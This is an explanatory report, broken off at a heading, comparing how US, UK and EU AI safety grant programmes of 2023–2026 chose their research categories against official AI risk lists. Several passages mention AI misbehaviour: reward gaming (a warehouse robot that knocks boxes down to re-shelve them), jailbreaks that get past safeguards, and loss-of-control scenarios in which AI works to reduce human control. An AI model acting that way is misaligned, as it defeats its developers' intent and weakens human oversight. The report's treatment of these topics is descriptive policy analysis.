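# Topic categories in government AI safety research grants, 2023–2026

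## Official lists of AI risks and how a research call sets its topics

Government grants for AI safety research fund work by universities, companies and charities on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Three large public funders ran such programmes between 2023 and 2026: the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that supports basic research; the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025; and the European Union. Each invited proposals through calls, which are public invitations that set out the topics, limits and budget for the research (the NSF's word is "solicitation"). The topics matter because researchers cannot apply with ideas that fall outside them.

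Over the same years, governments also published lists of AI risks. A risk taxonomy is a published list that sorts the ways AI could cause harm into named classes. An official risk list is a risk taxonomy that a government or an international body issued or commissioned. A funder could have copied its topics from one of these lists. Judging whether any funder did requires the exact class names, because the lists often use the same word for different things.

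### Four kinds of harm

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, as when a recommendation algorithm built to hold people's attention ends up showing them extremist content. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative. A malfunction is an unintended failure, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes institutions, markets, work or infrastructure, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. For example, publishers might stop hiring junior writers because a model drafts well enough.

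The boundary between misalignment and malfunction is unclear in official lists of AI risks. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) gives medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, alongside recommendation algorithms, as examples of misaligned systems already in use, though most engineers would call a misdiagnosis an error. It also calls discrimination by a biased model "a kind of alignment problem". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to act against "human intentions, values, or norms", and malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. By those definitions, much misalignment is also malfunction. The report accordingly lists loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, under malfunctions. A funder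 that supports "work on malfunctions" therefore may or may not be supporting alignment research.

### The lists, 2023 to 2026

The earliest of them, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (January 2023), mainly lists properties that an AI system ought to have, rather than risks. Congress had directed NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is the US government's standards body, to write a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The first part of the framework sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Valid and reliable" is the base for "safe", "secure and resilient", "explainable and interpretable", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair – with harmful bias managed", while "accountable and transparent" bears on all the others. Each can be turned into a risk by negating it, but "insecure system" doesn't specify who gets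 hurt or whether anybody intended it. The second part, the "Core", describes four functions of risk management (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST had circulated a concept paper and two drafts before publication, so a funder preparing a call in 2022 could have seen where the framework was heading. A revision is now in progress, according to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

Risk classes proper came in 2024 with the framework's companion for generative AI, *NIST AI 600-1*. NIST's test for including a risk was that generative AI either created it or made it worse, as the law firm's summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) explains. Twelve passed. The grouping that follows is for convenience and is not NIST's own:

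- Five concern hostile use or harmful output: "CBRN Information or Capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), "Information Security", "Information Integrity", "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" and "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content".
- "Confabulation", the confident statement of falsehoods, and "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" are closest to malfunction.
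- "Data Privacy" and "Intellectual Property" concern legal rights.
- "Human-AI Configuration" and "Value Chain and Component Integration" concern how people work with a system and how suppliers put it together.
- "Environmental Impacts" is the one plainly structural class.

No class name among the twelve refers to loss of control, or to jobs.

British officials instead sorted AI risks by cause. *Frontier AI* came out on 25 October 2023, a week before the world's first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and the UK government (2023) stated that the paper did not represent policy. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. The paper groups risks under three headings. "Societal harms" covers "Degradation of the information environment", "Labour market disruption" and "Bias, Fairness and Representational Harms". "Misuse" covers "Dual Use Science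 risks" (research that could serve weapons as well as medicine), "Cyber" and "Disinformation and Influence Operations". For "loss of control", the paper describes two routes: people gradually hand over decisions until they cannot easily take them back, or AI systems actively work to reduce human control. The paper treats market concentration, like weak testing and missing safety standards, as a "cross cutting" factor that aggravates other risks, and does not list it under any of the three headings.

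At the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed a far shorter text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It lists two classes of frontier risk, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. Fairness, privacy, transparency and bias appear in an earlier paragraph on AI in general, not among the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI.

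The summit also started a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, with an advisory panel of experts nominated by some 30 governments. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim edition published in May 2024, divided the risks into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept these classes in January 2025, as did Bengio, Clare and colleagues in February 2026, with changes only to the subcategories.

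| Class | Interim edition, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; Cyber offence; Dual use science risks | Harm to individuals through fake content; Manipulation of public opinion; Cyber offence; Biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; Influence and manipulation; Cyberattacks; Biological and chemical risks |
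| Malfunctions | Risks from product functionality issues; Risks from bias and underrepresentation; Loss of control | Reliability issues; Bias; Loss of control | Reliability challenges; Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks; Global AI divide; Market concentration risks and single points of failure; Risks to the environment; Risks to privacy; Copyright infringement | Labour market risks; Global AI R&D divide; Market concentration and single points of failure; Risks to the environment; Risks to privacy; Risks of copyright infringement | Labour market impacts; Risks to human autonomy |

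The three editions list thirteen, thirteen and eight subclasses of risk. Most of the reduction is in the systemic class, where only labour markets appear in all three editions. Market concentration, which the British treated as only an aggravating factor in 2023, had its own entry by May 2024 but no longer had one by 2026. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that their report now complements other assessments of risks such as bias and privacy. This narrowing divides the work between reports and does not imply that the dropped risks had shrunk. Still, a funder who copied the 2026 edition's list would have had no category for bias, which the 2025 edition included.

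The European list is backed by the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts developed the code, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies four risks: "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear", "Loss of control", "Cyber offence" and "Harmful manipulation". Companies that sign must always assess these four and must also look for others, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code lists five broad types of risk for that search: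 risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole.

The Code also includes misalignment, but at a different level. Samwald and colleagues list it with "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability" among the model "propensities" that may give rise to a risk. This scheme treats misalignment and malfunction as causes, and loss of control as a possible effect. None of the official lists has a top-level class named "misalignment". The closest is the Bletchley phrase about alignment with human intent.

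All the lists except NIST's include biological or similar weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or disinformation, and loss of control. Some of the same people worked on several of these lists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate bodies had reached the same view independently. Bengio sat on the expert panel that reviewed *Frontier AI*, chaired all three editions of the international report and chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code. Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the report's first two editions, was vice-chair of the same working group. NIST's lists, which came out of a separate process, have no class for loss of control.

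### Three meanings of "systemic"

The word "systemic" causes the most trouble. EU law defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In the international report, systemic risks come from how AI changes "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures", not directly from what AI can do. The two definitions are nearly opposite on the role of capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues warn readers about the conflict.

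The British use is different again, because it describes a kind of protection rather than a class of risk. The AI Safety Institute's question-and-answer document for its first grants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, defines systemic AI safety as the attempt "to safeguard societies and key infrastructure within them" from the risks of AI deployment. Its opposite is model safety, which aims to make the models themselves safer.

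If a criminal group used an AI model to attack hospital networks across a continent, the attack would count as cyber offence under the Code, and therefore as a systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues would class it as malicious use, which their scheme separates from systemic risk. The AI Safety Institute would classify research on the problem by its remedy, so a project to make the hospitals harder to disrupt would be systemic safety and a project to make the model refuse the attackers would be model safety. A total of "systemic" research across the three schemes would therefore combine different kinds of work. Using "EU systemic risk" for the legal term and "structural risk" for harm from changed institutions and markets keeps these two meanings separate.

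### From policy aim to funded project

A research call starts from a policy aim. Officials turn the aim into topic text, add exclusions and set rules on who may apply. Reviewers then rank the proposals, and the funder decides which ones receive awards. A risk category can drop out at nearly every step, but it can enter at fewer of them.

Ministers can remove a category before a call is written. *Frontier AI* grouped risks under three headings, but the UK government's introduction to the Bletchley summit limited the focus to two, misuse and loss of control, and pointed to the OECD, the Council of Europe and others for work on other harms. A call's aim can also bring a category in. About a year later, the effects of AI on society, which the summit's focus had left out, became the whole aim of the Systemic AI Safety Grants.

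The call's topic text is the other main way that categories enter a grant programme. The AI Safety Institute made the scope of its call "deliberately broad", covering significant new risks to the economy, critical national infrastructure, and sectors including education, media, law and health. One stated goal was to crowdsource ideas about what problems AI would bring. Unlike a closed list of topics, this kind of text lets applicants introduce categories that officials had not thought of.

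A research call can exclude topics without listing them. The Institute did this by contrasting its grants with work on the safety of models themselves, which put projects on training better-aligned models out of scope. It also asked for research on challenges over the next two to five years, so a scenario that its proponents place further off would have been hard to fit in.

Eligibility rules can affect how many proposals a call receives on each risk, even though they don't mention any risks. The grants were worth up to £200,000, the project leader had to work for an eligible organisation in the UK, and international partners could receive at most 30 per cent of the cost. If the specialists in a risk mostly work abroad, or their experiments need a lot of computing power, fewer proposals on that risk will arrive. It is difficult to say how much this mattered in practice, because the effect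 consists of applications that nobody sent.

Outside reviewers first assessed and sifted the applications, and an expert panel then judged the shortlist. The Institute expected heavy demand and said it might use partial randomisation in the sift, which means choosing among some of the applications by lottery. A lottery is fair to applicants, but it is more likely to eliminate a small category than a large one. If the draw keeps a share p of the applications that enter it, a category with k applications in the draw loses all of them with a probability of roughly (1 − p)^k. If half are kept, that probability is about one in four for a category with two applications and one in a thousand for a category with ten.

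The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, two public research funders, administered the review, but the AI Safety Institute reserved the final selection for itself, on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives". That wording allowed the Institute to prefer a spread of topics over the strict order of scores, which could determine whether a category received funding. The categories were fixed by the time of the award, but only for that round, since the Institute expected the results of the first phase to guide its funding decisions in the second.

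A subject may therefore be missing from the list of funded projects because the funder did not want it, because nobody eligible applied, or because the proposals were poor or unlucky. The topic text is evidence about whether the funder wanted the subject, but the list of awards alone does not show which explanation is correct.

### Grants, contracts and four ways to divide the subject

The funding described above consists of grants, which pay for research that the applicant designs. Governments also buy research through procurement contracts, in which the government specifies the work and receives the result. The European Commission used this approach in its 2025 *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender for technical assistance on AI safety, requesting risk-modelling workshops, regular briefings and evaluation tools that would stay private to the Commission. Winners of the British grants, by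 contrast, kept their intellectual property and had to release any software under an open-source licence.

The difference also affects which risks get money. The Commission split its tender into six lots, which are separately budgeted parts of a procurement contract, and assigned five of them to particular risks. Bidders compete within a lot, so if few bid on manipulation, that lot's budget does not move to cyberattacks. In a grant call with a single budget, a shortage of proposals on one risk can shift money to another without anyone deciding it should.

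Such lots divide the subject by named risk. Funders in these years also divided it by technical property, as in the NSF's calls; by part of society, as in the Systemic AI Safety Grants; and by academic discipline, as in the Alignment Project, a later fund from the same British institute. NIST's seven characteristics would suit a division by technical property, but the other official lists name harms or causes of harm. A project on a model's robustness might help against jailbreaks, which are misuse, or against errors in unfamiliar conditions, which are malfunctions, and readers often can't tell which from its title. Comparing a programme divided in one of these other ways with a risk list requires a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of two classifications. If the funder has not stated the matches, whoever draws up the table has to decide on them, and another reader could reasonably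 fill in some rows differently.

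## The US National Science Foundation: categories based on technical properties

The NSF's call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, appeared on 27 February 2023, a month after NIST's framework and eight months before the Bletchley summit. It could have drawn on NIST's seven characteristics, but not on the later lists of harms. Like NIST's framework, it divided the subject by properties of the system. A "learning-enabled system" is any system with machine-learning components, so the term covers chatbots as well as cars that have learned to recognise pedestrians.

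The call was probably also influenced by the older research community that studies cyber-physical systems (machines, such as cars and power grids, that software controls), and much of it reads as if engineers from that field had written it. In September 2022 the NSF had held a workshop on safe and trusted AI, which CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022) announced to researchers in the field. The workshop emphasized formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that a system meets a specification.

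### What the NSF meant by safety

The NSF named five notions of safety and left the list open. It did not define them, so the examples here are only illustrations:

- Robustness: a car's camera still recognises a stop sign in fog.
- Reliability amid uncertainty: a diagnostic program that reports 90 per cent confidence is right about nine times in ten.
- Resilience to tail risks, meaning rare but severe events: a power-grid controller copes with a storm worse than any in its training data.
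- Safe generalisation in unseen domains: a delivery robot trained in Phoenix does not become dangerous in Boston.
- Reliability under human error: an infusion pump queries the dose when a nurse misplaces a decimal point.

These notions overlap. For example, fog could count as an unseen domain, and the storm as a test of robustness. Applicants did not have to choose one notion, so nobody can simply look up how many awards went to each.

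The NSF mainly criticised how developers test models. Developers usually score a model on a fixed set of examples, which gives little assurance about conditions that the examples don't contain, and checking every possible input may be impossible. The NSF therefore suggested generating test data systematically from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" environments. It also wanted better monitoring, so that operators would notice unexpected hazards or odd behaviour while the system was in use. In 2023 it treated what researchers now call interpretability as optional, saying that "in some instances" safety might require "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find behaviour that no external test would reveal.

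Evidence was not optional. Applicants had to propose an "end-to-end" guarantee, one that holds for the whole system and not just for a component. A pedestrian detector that is 99 per cent accurate doesn't make a car safe if the brakes respond too late. The NSF accepted both mathematical and empirical guarantees and prescribed no formula, but a common form is:

*In every environment e in a stated set E, the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within time T is at most δ.*

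The four required sections of a proposal followed the parts of such a statement quite closely. Under "Components", applicants described the learned parts and justified using them. Under "Rationale", they explained in plain language what the guarantee was and why the system needed it. The "Safety Plan" covered the assumptions about the environment (the set E) and a technique, at least partly automated, for establishing how far the guarantee held. "Validation" covered simulations, prototypes and trials. The NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections.

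A driverless car suits this format because engineers can write down which states are unsafe, such as being within a metre of a cyclist at speed, and test the guarantee on a small model car. Specifying which sentences are unsafe for a chatbot is much harder. In *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a workshop for the programme's investigators and other researchers, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that safety is "less well-defined" for chatbots and for systems that recommend medical treatment. They add that autonomous systems were the catalyst for the programme and that most of its investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The call was open to work on healthcare, finance and criminal justice, but its rules on evidence favoured people who already worked with specifications.

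### "Competently achieving unintended objectives"

The call's introduction covers misalignment in its definition of undesirable behaviour, although none of the five notions mentions it by name. The definition includes "overt blunders", such as crashes and prediction errors, and "silent failures". The NSF gave two examples of silent failures: unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data, and "competently achieving unintended objectives". NSF staff repeated the definition word for word when they invited researchers to a webinar about the call.

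The word "competently" matters because a system can be skilled at doing the wrong thing. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each box it puts on a shelf, and learns to knock boxes down so that it can shelve them again. It would get full marks on a test of its abilities, because it sees accurately, grips securely and never crashes. A more capable robot would waste more time.

The evidence requirement is poorly suited to this kind of failure. A guarantee shows that a system meets its specification, but misalignment often begins with a specification that leaves out something people care about. A sound proof that the robot never hits a worker would not address the problem with the boxes. Applicants had to explain in plain English why their safety property mattered, which gave reviewers a chance to notice if it was the wrong one. But applicants who wanted to study how to discover the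 right specification had to use a format designed for people who already had one.

### What the NSF left out

Three of the call's exclusions stopped applicants from relabelling ordinary machine learning as safety research. The NSF refused proposals that applied existing methods without considering safety characteristics such as robustness or tail risks, studied learning-enabled systems without studying their safety, or would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy.

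The other exclusion concerned attacks: "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". That ruled out work on doctored road signs, poisoned training data and jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The line was awkward to draw because research on accidents and research on attacks often use the same mathematics. Verification tools for image classifiers, for example, commonly try to prove that the output stays the same for every image x′ within a distance ε of the original x. The proof is equally valid whether rain or an attacker altered the pixels. An applicant could therefore propose much the same technique, provided that the proposal addressed accidental changes such as those caused by rain.

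Misuse research was left out more fully than the wording of the exclusion suggests. The exclusion doesn't strictly cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, because the terrorist isn't attacking the chatbot, at least until it refuses and they try to get around the refusal. But none of the five notions of safety covers this case either, since "human error" means mistakes, not malice. The list was open, so an applicant could still have proposed work on misuse, but the proposal would have needed an end-to-end guarantee for a system whose user is the danger, without treating that user as an adversary.

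The NSF did not explain the exclusion in the call. One plausible reason is that it funded security research through other programmes. CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes one such award, made to Fanxin Kong under the NSF's CAREER scheme for early-career academics, for research on protecting safe learning systems from attacks during training and operation. This is almost exactly the subject excluded from the 2023 call, so the exclusion is poor evidence that the NSF as a whole had no interest in it.

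The boundary also weakened over time. When the funded investigators met in Philadelphia in February 2025, the organisers gave one of the four working groups the theme "Attacks and Defenses". Alur and colleagues list safety with respect to adversaries as one of three basic kinds, along with safety with respect to the system's states and to people.

### The money and the private partners

The NSF planned to spend $20 million, split equally between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. "Synergy" projects could receive up to $1.5 million over four years and had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. The NSF planned to make up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards at each of the two deadlines, which would total $10 million per deadline if every award were the maximum size. Only US universities and non-profit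 research organisations could apply. The budget was not divided by topic, so proposals on robustness and monitoring competed for the same money.

Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures, took part. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Open Philanthropy, which also provides most of the news site's funding, as the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which would use it to fund research on guaranteeing the safety of machine-learning systems, and categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. If the grant counted towards the planned $20 million, it made up a quarter of the total.

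The NSF managed the review and made the decisions, and the partners had no vote. They could observe the review and read unattributed reviews and panel summaries, and they would receive the projects' reports. The partners' employees could not join a proposal, even unpaid. Any influence the partners had on the categories must therefore have come through the wording of the call. Unintended objectives and the inner workings of models were familiar concerns in the alignment research that Open Philanthropy supported, but no phrase in the call is attributed to either partner.

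### The awards

According to NSF, the first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. That was two more than planned, at an average of just under $1 million each. The awards date from 2023. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), written for the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, described two of them on 12 December 2023. The trade-press article *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024) reported the same 11 projects as news on 28 June 2024, so relying on its date would put the funding in the wrong year.

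The second-round awards are harder to identify than those of the first. Proposal titles had to begin with "SLES", the programme's initials, which helps to identify awards (although joint projects carry "Collaborative Research" in front). One award with such a title, number 2415479, runs from October 2024 to September 2027. The rest have to be inferred from the agenda of the Philadelphia meeting, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, which lists short talks by 21 of the programme's investigators. Twelve of the speakers can be matched by name, university or subject to ten of the 11 first-round projects. The other nine match no first-round project, and one of them holds the companion grant to award 2415479. The NSF had also planned nine awards for the year, so these nine speakers probably represent the second round, or most of it, since a project whose investigators gave no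 talk would be missing.

The NSF did not label its awards by property or application, so the labels in the last two columns of the table are based on its short summaries for the first round and mostly on talk titles for the second. The table lists one main property for each project.

| Round | Project | Main property | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detecting unfamiliar data (Wisconsin–Madison) | Monitoring | Not specific |
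| 1 | Vision-based safety supervisor (Princeton) | Monitoring | Vehicles and robots |
| 1 | Changing conditions in power systems (Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley) | Safe generalisation | Power grids |
| 1 | Distributional reinforcement learning (Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State) | Tail risks | Not specific |
| 1 | Reinforcement learning with guarantees (Pennsylvania) | Uncertainty | Vehicles and robots |
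| 1 | Theory of generative AI safety (Harvard) | Unintended objectives | Language models |
| 1 | "Guaranteed Tubes" (Illinois, South Carolina) | Robustness | Vehicles and robots |
| 1 | Offline design and online adaptation (Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley) | Uncertainty | Not specific |
| 1 | CRASH, stress tests for driving software (Virginia) | Tail risks | Vehicles and robots |
| 1 | Qualitative and quantitative safety assessment (Nebraska, Augusta) | Uncertainty | Vehicles and robots |
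| 1 | Safety constraints on sequential generation (UCLA, Illinois) | Robustness | Language models |
| 2 | Model-based and model-free learning (Cornell, Georgia Tech) | Monitoring | Vehicles and robots |
| 2, probably | Safe reward and policy learning (Utah) | Unintended objectives | Not specific |
| 2, probably | Editing models (Illinois) | Inspection and repair | Not specific |
| 2, probably | Safe graph neural networks (Illinois) | Unclear | Not specific |
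| 2, probably | Safe multi-agent systems (Southern California) | Unclear | Not specific |
| 2, probably | Robots that help older people at home (New Hampshire) | Unclear | Vehicles and robots |
| 2, probably | "No Bad Surprises", on human norms (Oregon State) | Unintended objectives | Not specific |
| 2, probably | Near-collision tests for vehicles (Purdue) | Tail risks | Vehicles and robots |
| 2, probably | Long-term safety of human–AI ecosystems (Ohio State) | Unclear | Not specific |

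Eight of the twenty projects concern vehicles or robots, two concern language models and similar generative systems, one concerns power grids, and nine have no particular application. The NSF's call named medicine, finance and criminal justice, but no project is mainly about medicine, though the New Hampshire robots might count, and none is about finance or criminal justice. A project can be hard to assign to one application. For example, Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, says the "Guaranteed Tubes" project could affect transport, space exploration, healthcare and power infrastructure.

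The projects are spread more evenly across the technical properties. Monitoring, uncertainty, tail risks and unintended objectives have three projects each, robustness has two, and safe generalisation and inspection have one each. No project is mainly about human error. The remaining four can't be categorised from their titles.

Three projects are counted under unintended objectives, the category closest to misalignment research, but some of the classifications are close calls. The Harvard and Oregon State projects seem safe to include, because Harvard's researchers wanted mathematical assurance that generative AI would not stray from its intended behaviour, and the Oregon State title refers to "aligning agent and human norms". The Utah project is about learning what people want a system to achieve, but its title ends with "under uncertainty", so a stricter reader would put it in a different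 category. A more generous reader would add the UCLA project, because the NSF's summary includes aligning AI with human values, alongside preventing discrimination and reducing unexpected failures. The plausible range is two to four projects out of twenty.

Although the NSF's categories were based on technical properties, one talk dealt with misuse. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke in Philadelphia on "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". Watermarks are hidden signals that let others recognise AI output, and they matter mainly when somebody wants to pass that output off as human. The talk probably came out of Harvard's award. If so, the money for guarantees on generative AI also paid for research on a defence against deception.

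### One award, from call to abstract

The Cornell and Georgia Tech project shows how a call's categories can carry over into an award. Its abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, opens with the NSF's observation that systems are growing in size and acquiring new capabilities. It then repeats word for word the NSF's criticism of testing, that "such static coverage provides only limited assurance when exposed to unprecedented conditions". The project also has the same aim as the programme, that designers should ensure safety "with high levels of confidence".

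A model-based system predicts how the world will respond to its actions and plans accordingly, while a model-free system learns from experience which actions work. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) addresses how to make each kind safe and how to keep them safe when they interact. It describes an offline strategy for monitoring a system for abnormal behaviour and an online learning method guaranteed to converge within a time fixed in advance.

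The award abstract keeps the call's topics of robustness to extreme events and monitoring, as well as its demand for guarantees. It leaves out unintended objectives, human error and the inspection of learned models, and it refers to "complex" environments instead of "high-stakes" ones. The borrowed language is good evidence of what the applicants thought the NSF wanted, but weaker evidence of what they will do with three years of funding.

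The abstract of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project by Nebraska and Augusta University, defines safety as protection from "accidental failures", such as hitting another vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. This definition covers only what the official lists call malfunction. The researchers planned a new language for stating requirements about what a system does over time, with methods that would give both a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure of safety. According to a copy of an NSF record of the award, they would test the methods on small autonomous racing cars, in line with the call's validation rule.

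### What the United States funded afterwards

The programme had no third deadline, and the NSF has since archived it. Research on its subjects continued elsewhere in the agency, sometimes on a larger scale. The NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for a platform that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. This grant was equal to most of the first round's total cost, although the 2023 call had treated the subject as an occasional need. The NSF also used general research funds for an award on language-model safety in addiction recovery and mental health support.

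Other federal funding used different categories. In May 2024, a pilot run by the NSF and the Department of Energy had five goals, covering testing, reliability, privacy and interpretability, vulnerability to attacks, and alignment, according to Drexel Magazine's *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim*. In August 2026, the Department of Energy was supporting work to protect the AI that helps run the electricity grid, according to the University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026).

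The next federal programme with its own AI safety categories originated in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* promised a series of major initiatives within weeks, beginning with new AI research institutes. The joint programme, AI Forge, did not publish its topics until June 2026.

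DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, five under each of three headings. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January. Two of the headings reverse decisions the NSF made in 2023. The NSF said then that safety may need interpretability "in some instances", but interpretability is now a third of the programme. Adversarial robustness, which the NSF had excluded, is another third, and NSF staff now describe the goal as AI that keeps working under attack by "a thinking adversary". This covers attacks on the government's own systems, but there is still no category for people using AI to harm others.

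Misalignment comes under the remaining heading, AI control. DARPA attributes many AI failures to "failures of intent", which it says come from training objectives that don't capture what people want or from "goal misgeneralization", in which a capability that worked in training fails badly in a new situation. Alignment researchers generally use the latter term more narrowly, for a model that stays capable in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. DARPA's wording would also cover a model that had simply stopped working, so it still doesn't clearly separate misalignment from malfunction.

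Unlike applicants to the NSF in 2023, applicants to AI Forge have to choose a category. Each university may submit one proposal, addressing one challenge under one heading, according to *About AI Forge*, the website of GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's portal. Winners receive a subcontract from Riverside Research, which handles the solicitation, so the arrangement falls somewhere between a grant and a procurement contract, with officials setting the challenge and researchers designing the work. In the first cycle, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, the same ceiling as a Synergy project, but over 12 months instead of four years. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), an earlier letter from the programme manager to universities, mentioned a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more.

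The categories had already changed by November 2026, when GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for a second cycle under four headings instead of three. The new heading, "AI Assurance", covers verifying difficult results and justifying continued trust in a system, which is close to what the NSF had meant by end-to-end evidence. Some of its topics came from other categories. In June, checking scientific results that exceed human expertise was an interpretability challenge, and evaluation for "mission assurance" was in the control category. Anyone comparing interpretability spending between the two cycles will have to allow for these moves.

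Calls had followed the Action Plan by late 2026, but there was no public sign of awards. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses from universities to its first request for information. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first cycle had closed by August, while the portal counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The November page listed no awards. NSF's *Super Intelligence*, the agency's AI page, named as an executive order of September 2026 required, puts its investment in AI as a whole at over $700 million a year. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, at its planned $10 million a year, would have been less than 1.5 per cent of that.

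## UK systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund: categories based on society and security

The UK AI Safety Institute's first grants programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded work to protect the people, services and institutions around AI systems. It excluded work on making AI systems themselves safer, which the NSF funded. The subject was new to the Institute, whose staff had until then concentrated on how people could misuse models and how models could cause harm by accident, according to its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). The Institute now argued that the risks from models also depended on "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate".

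### Where the Institute drew the line

The clearest guide to the boundary is an example about misinformation in the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) to make its answers more factual was out of scope, but finding ways to help people trust legitimate content online, even when AI output is often unreliable, was in scope. Ministers had given a similar example when they announced the money, in which a project could act on the platforms that spread fake images but not on the models that generate them.

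The AI Security Institute divided research on cyberattacks between its own staff, who already tested how much a model could help an attacker, and grant-holders, who would do systemic research. In its introduction to the programme, the Institute said that systemic research would cover how vulnerable critical infrastructure was to cyberattacks and how to reduce that vulnerability, including by using AI in defence.

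Dividing the subject this way makes the attacker's intent less important. If a false story about a bank's collapse spreads online, the bank needs a fast and credible way to reply, whether a fraudster wrote the story or a chatbot made it up. The official risk lists would put the first case under misuse and the second under malfunction, but one systemic project could deal with both.

The Institute particularly hoped to attract researchers from sociotechnical AI research, which studies AI together with the people and organisations that use it, and from safety science, a branch of engineering that studies how to make whole systems and their infrastructure safer. It cited a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues on sociotechnical evaluation of generative AI and a 2022 paper by Dobbe on system safety and AI.

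If a hospital uses software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, a sociotechnical researcher might study whether nurses stop questioning the software's ranking when the ward is busy. A safety scientist might trace how a wrong ranking could get past every check between the software and the patient. Neither needs to examine the model's internals, and the Institute did not ask for the kind of end-to-end guarantee that the NSF had required.

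The guidance listed 15 sample topics. Five cut across society: tools for monitoring risks, markets and insurance for AI risks, infrastructure for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with limited supervision), governance tools, and relying on AI too much or too little. The other ten each covered a part of society:

- democracy and media
- education
- the economy and the labour market
- health, biosafety and biosecurity
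- finance and insurance
- law
- emergency services
- transport
- food, water and energy
- communications and information technology

The Institute worked through one question in detail, which was how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI for legal and medical information. Existing tests such as MedQA measure how well a model answers medical questions but not how many patients act on the answers, information the Institute said public bodies lacked. Some other topics were closer to model safety, such as how "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, affects how agents deal with one another.

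### From the Seoul summit to 20 grants

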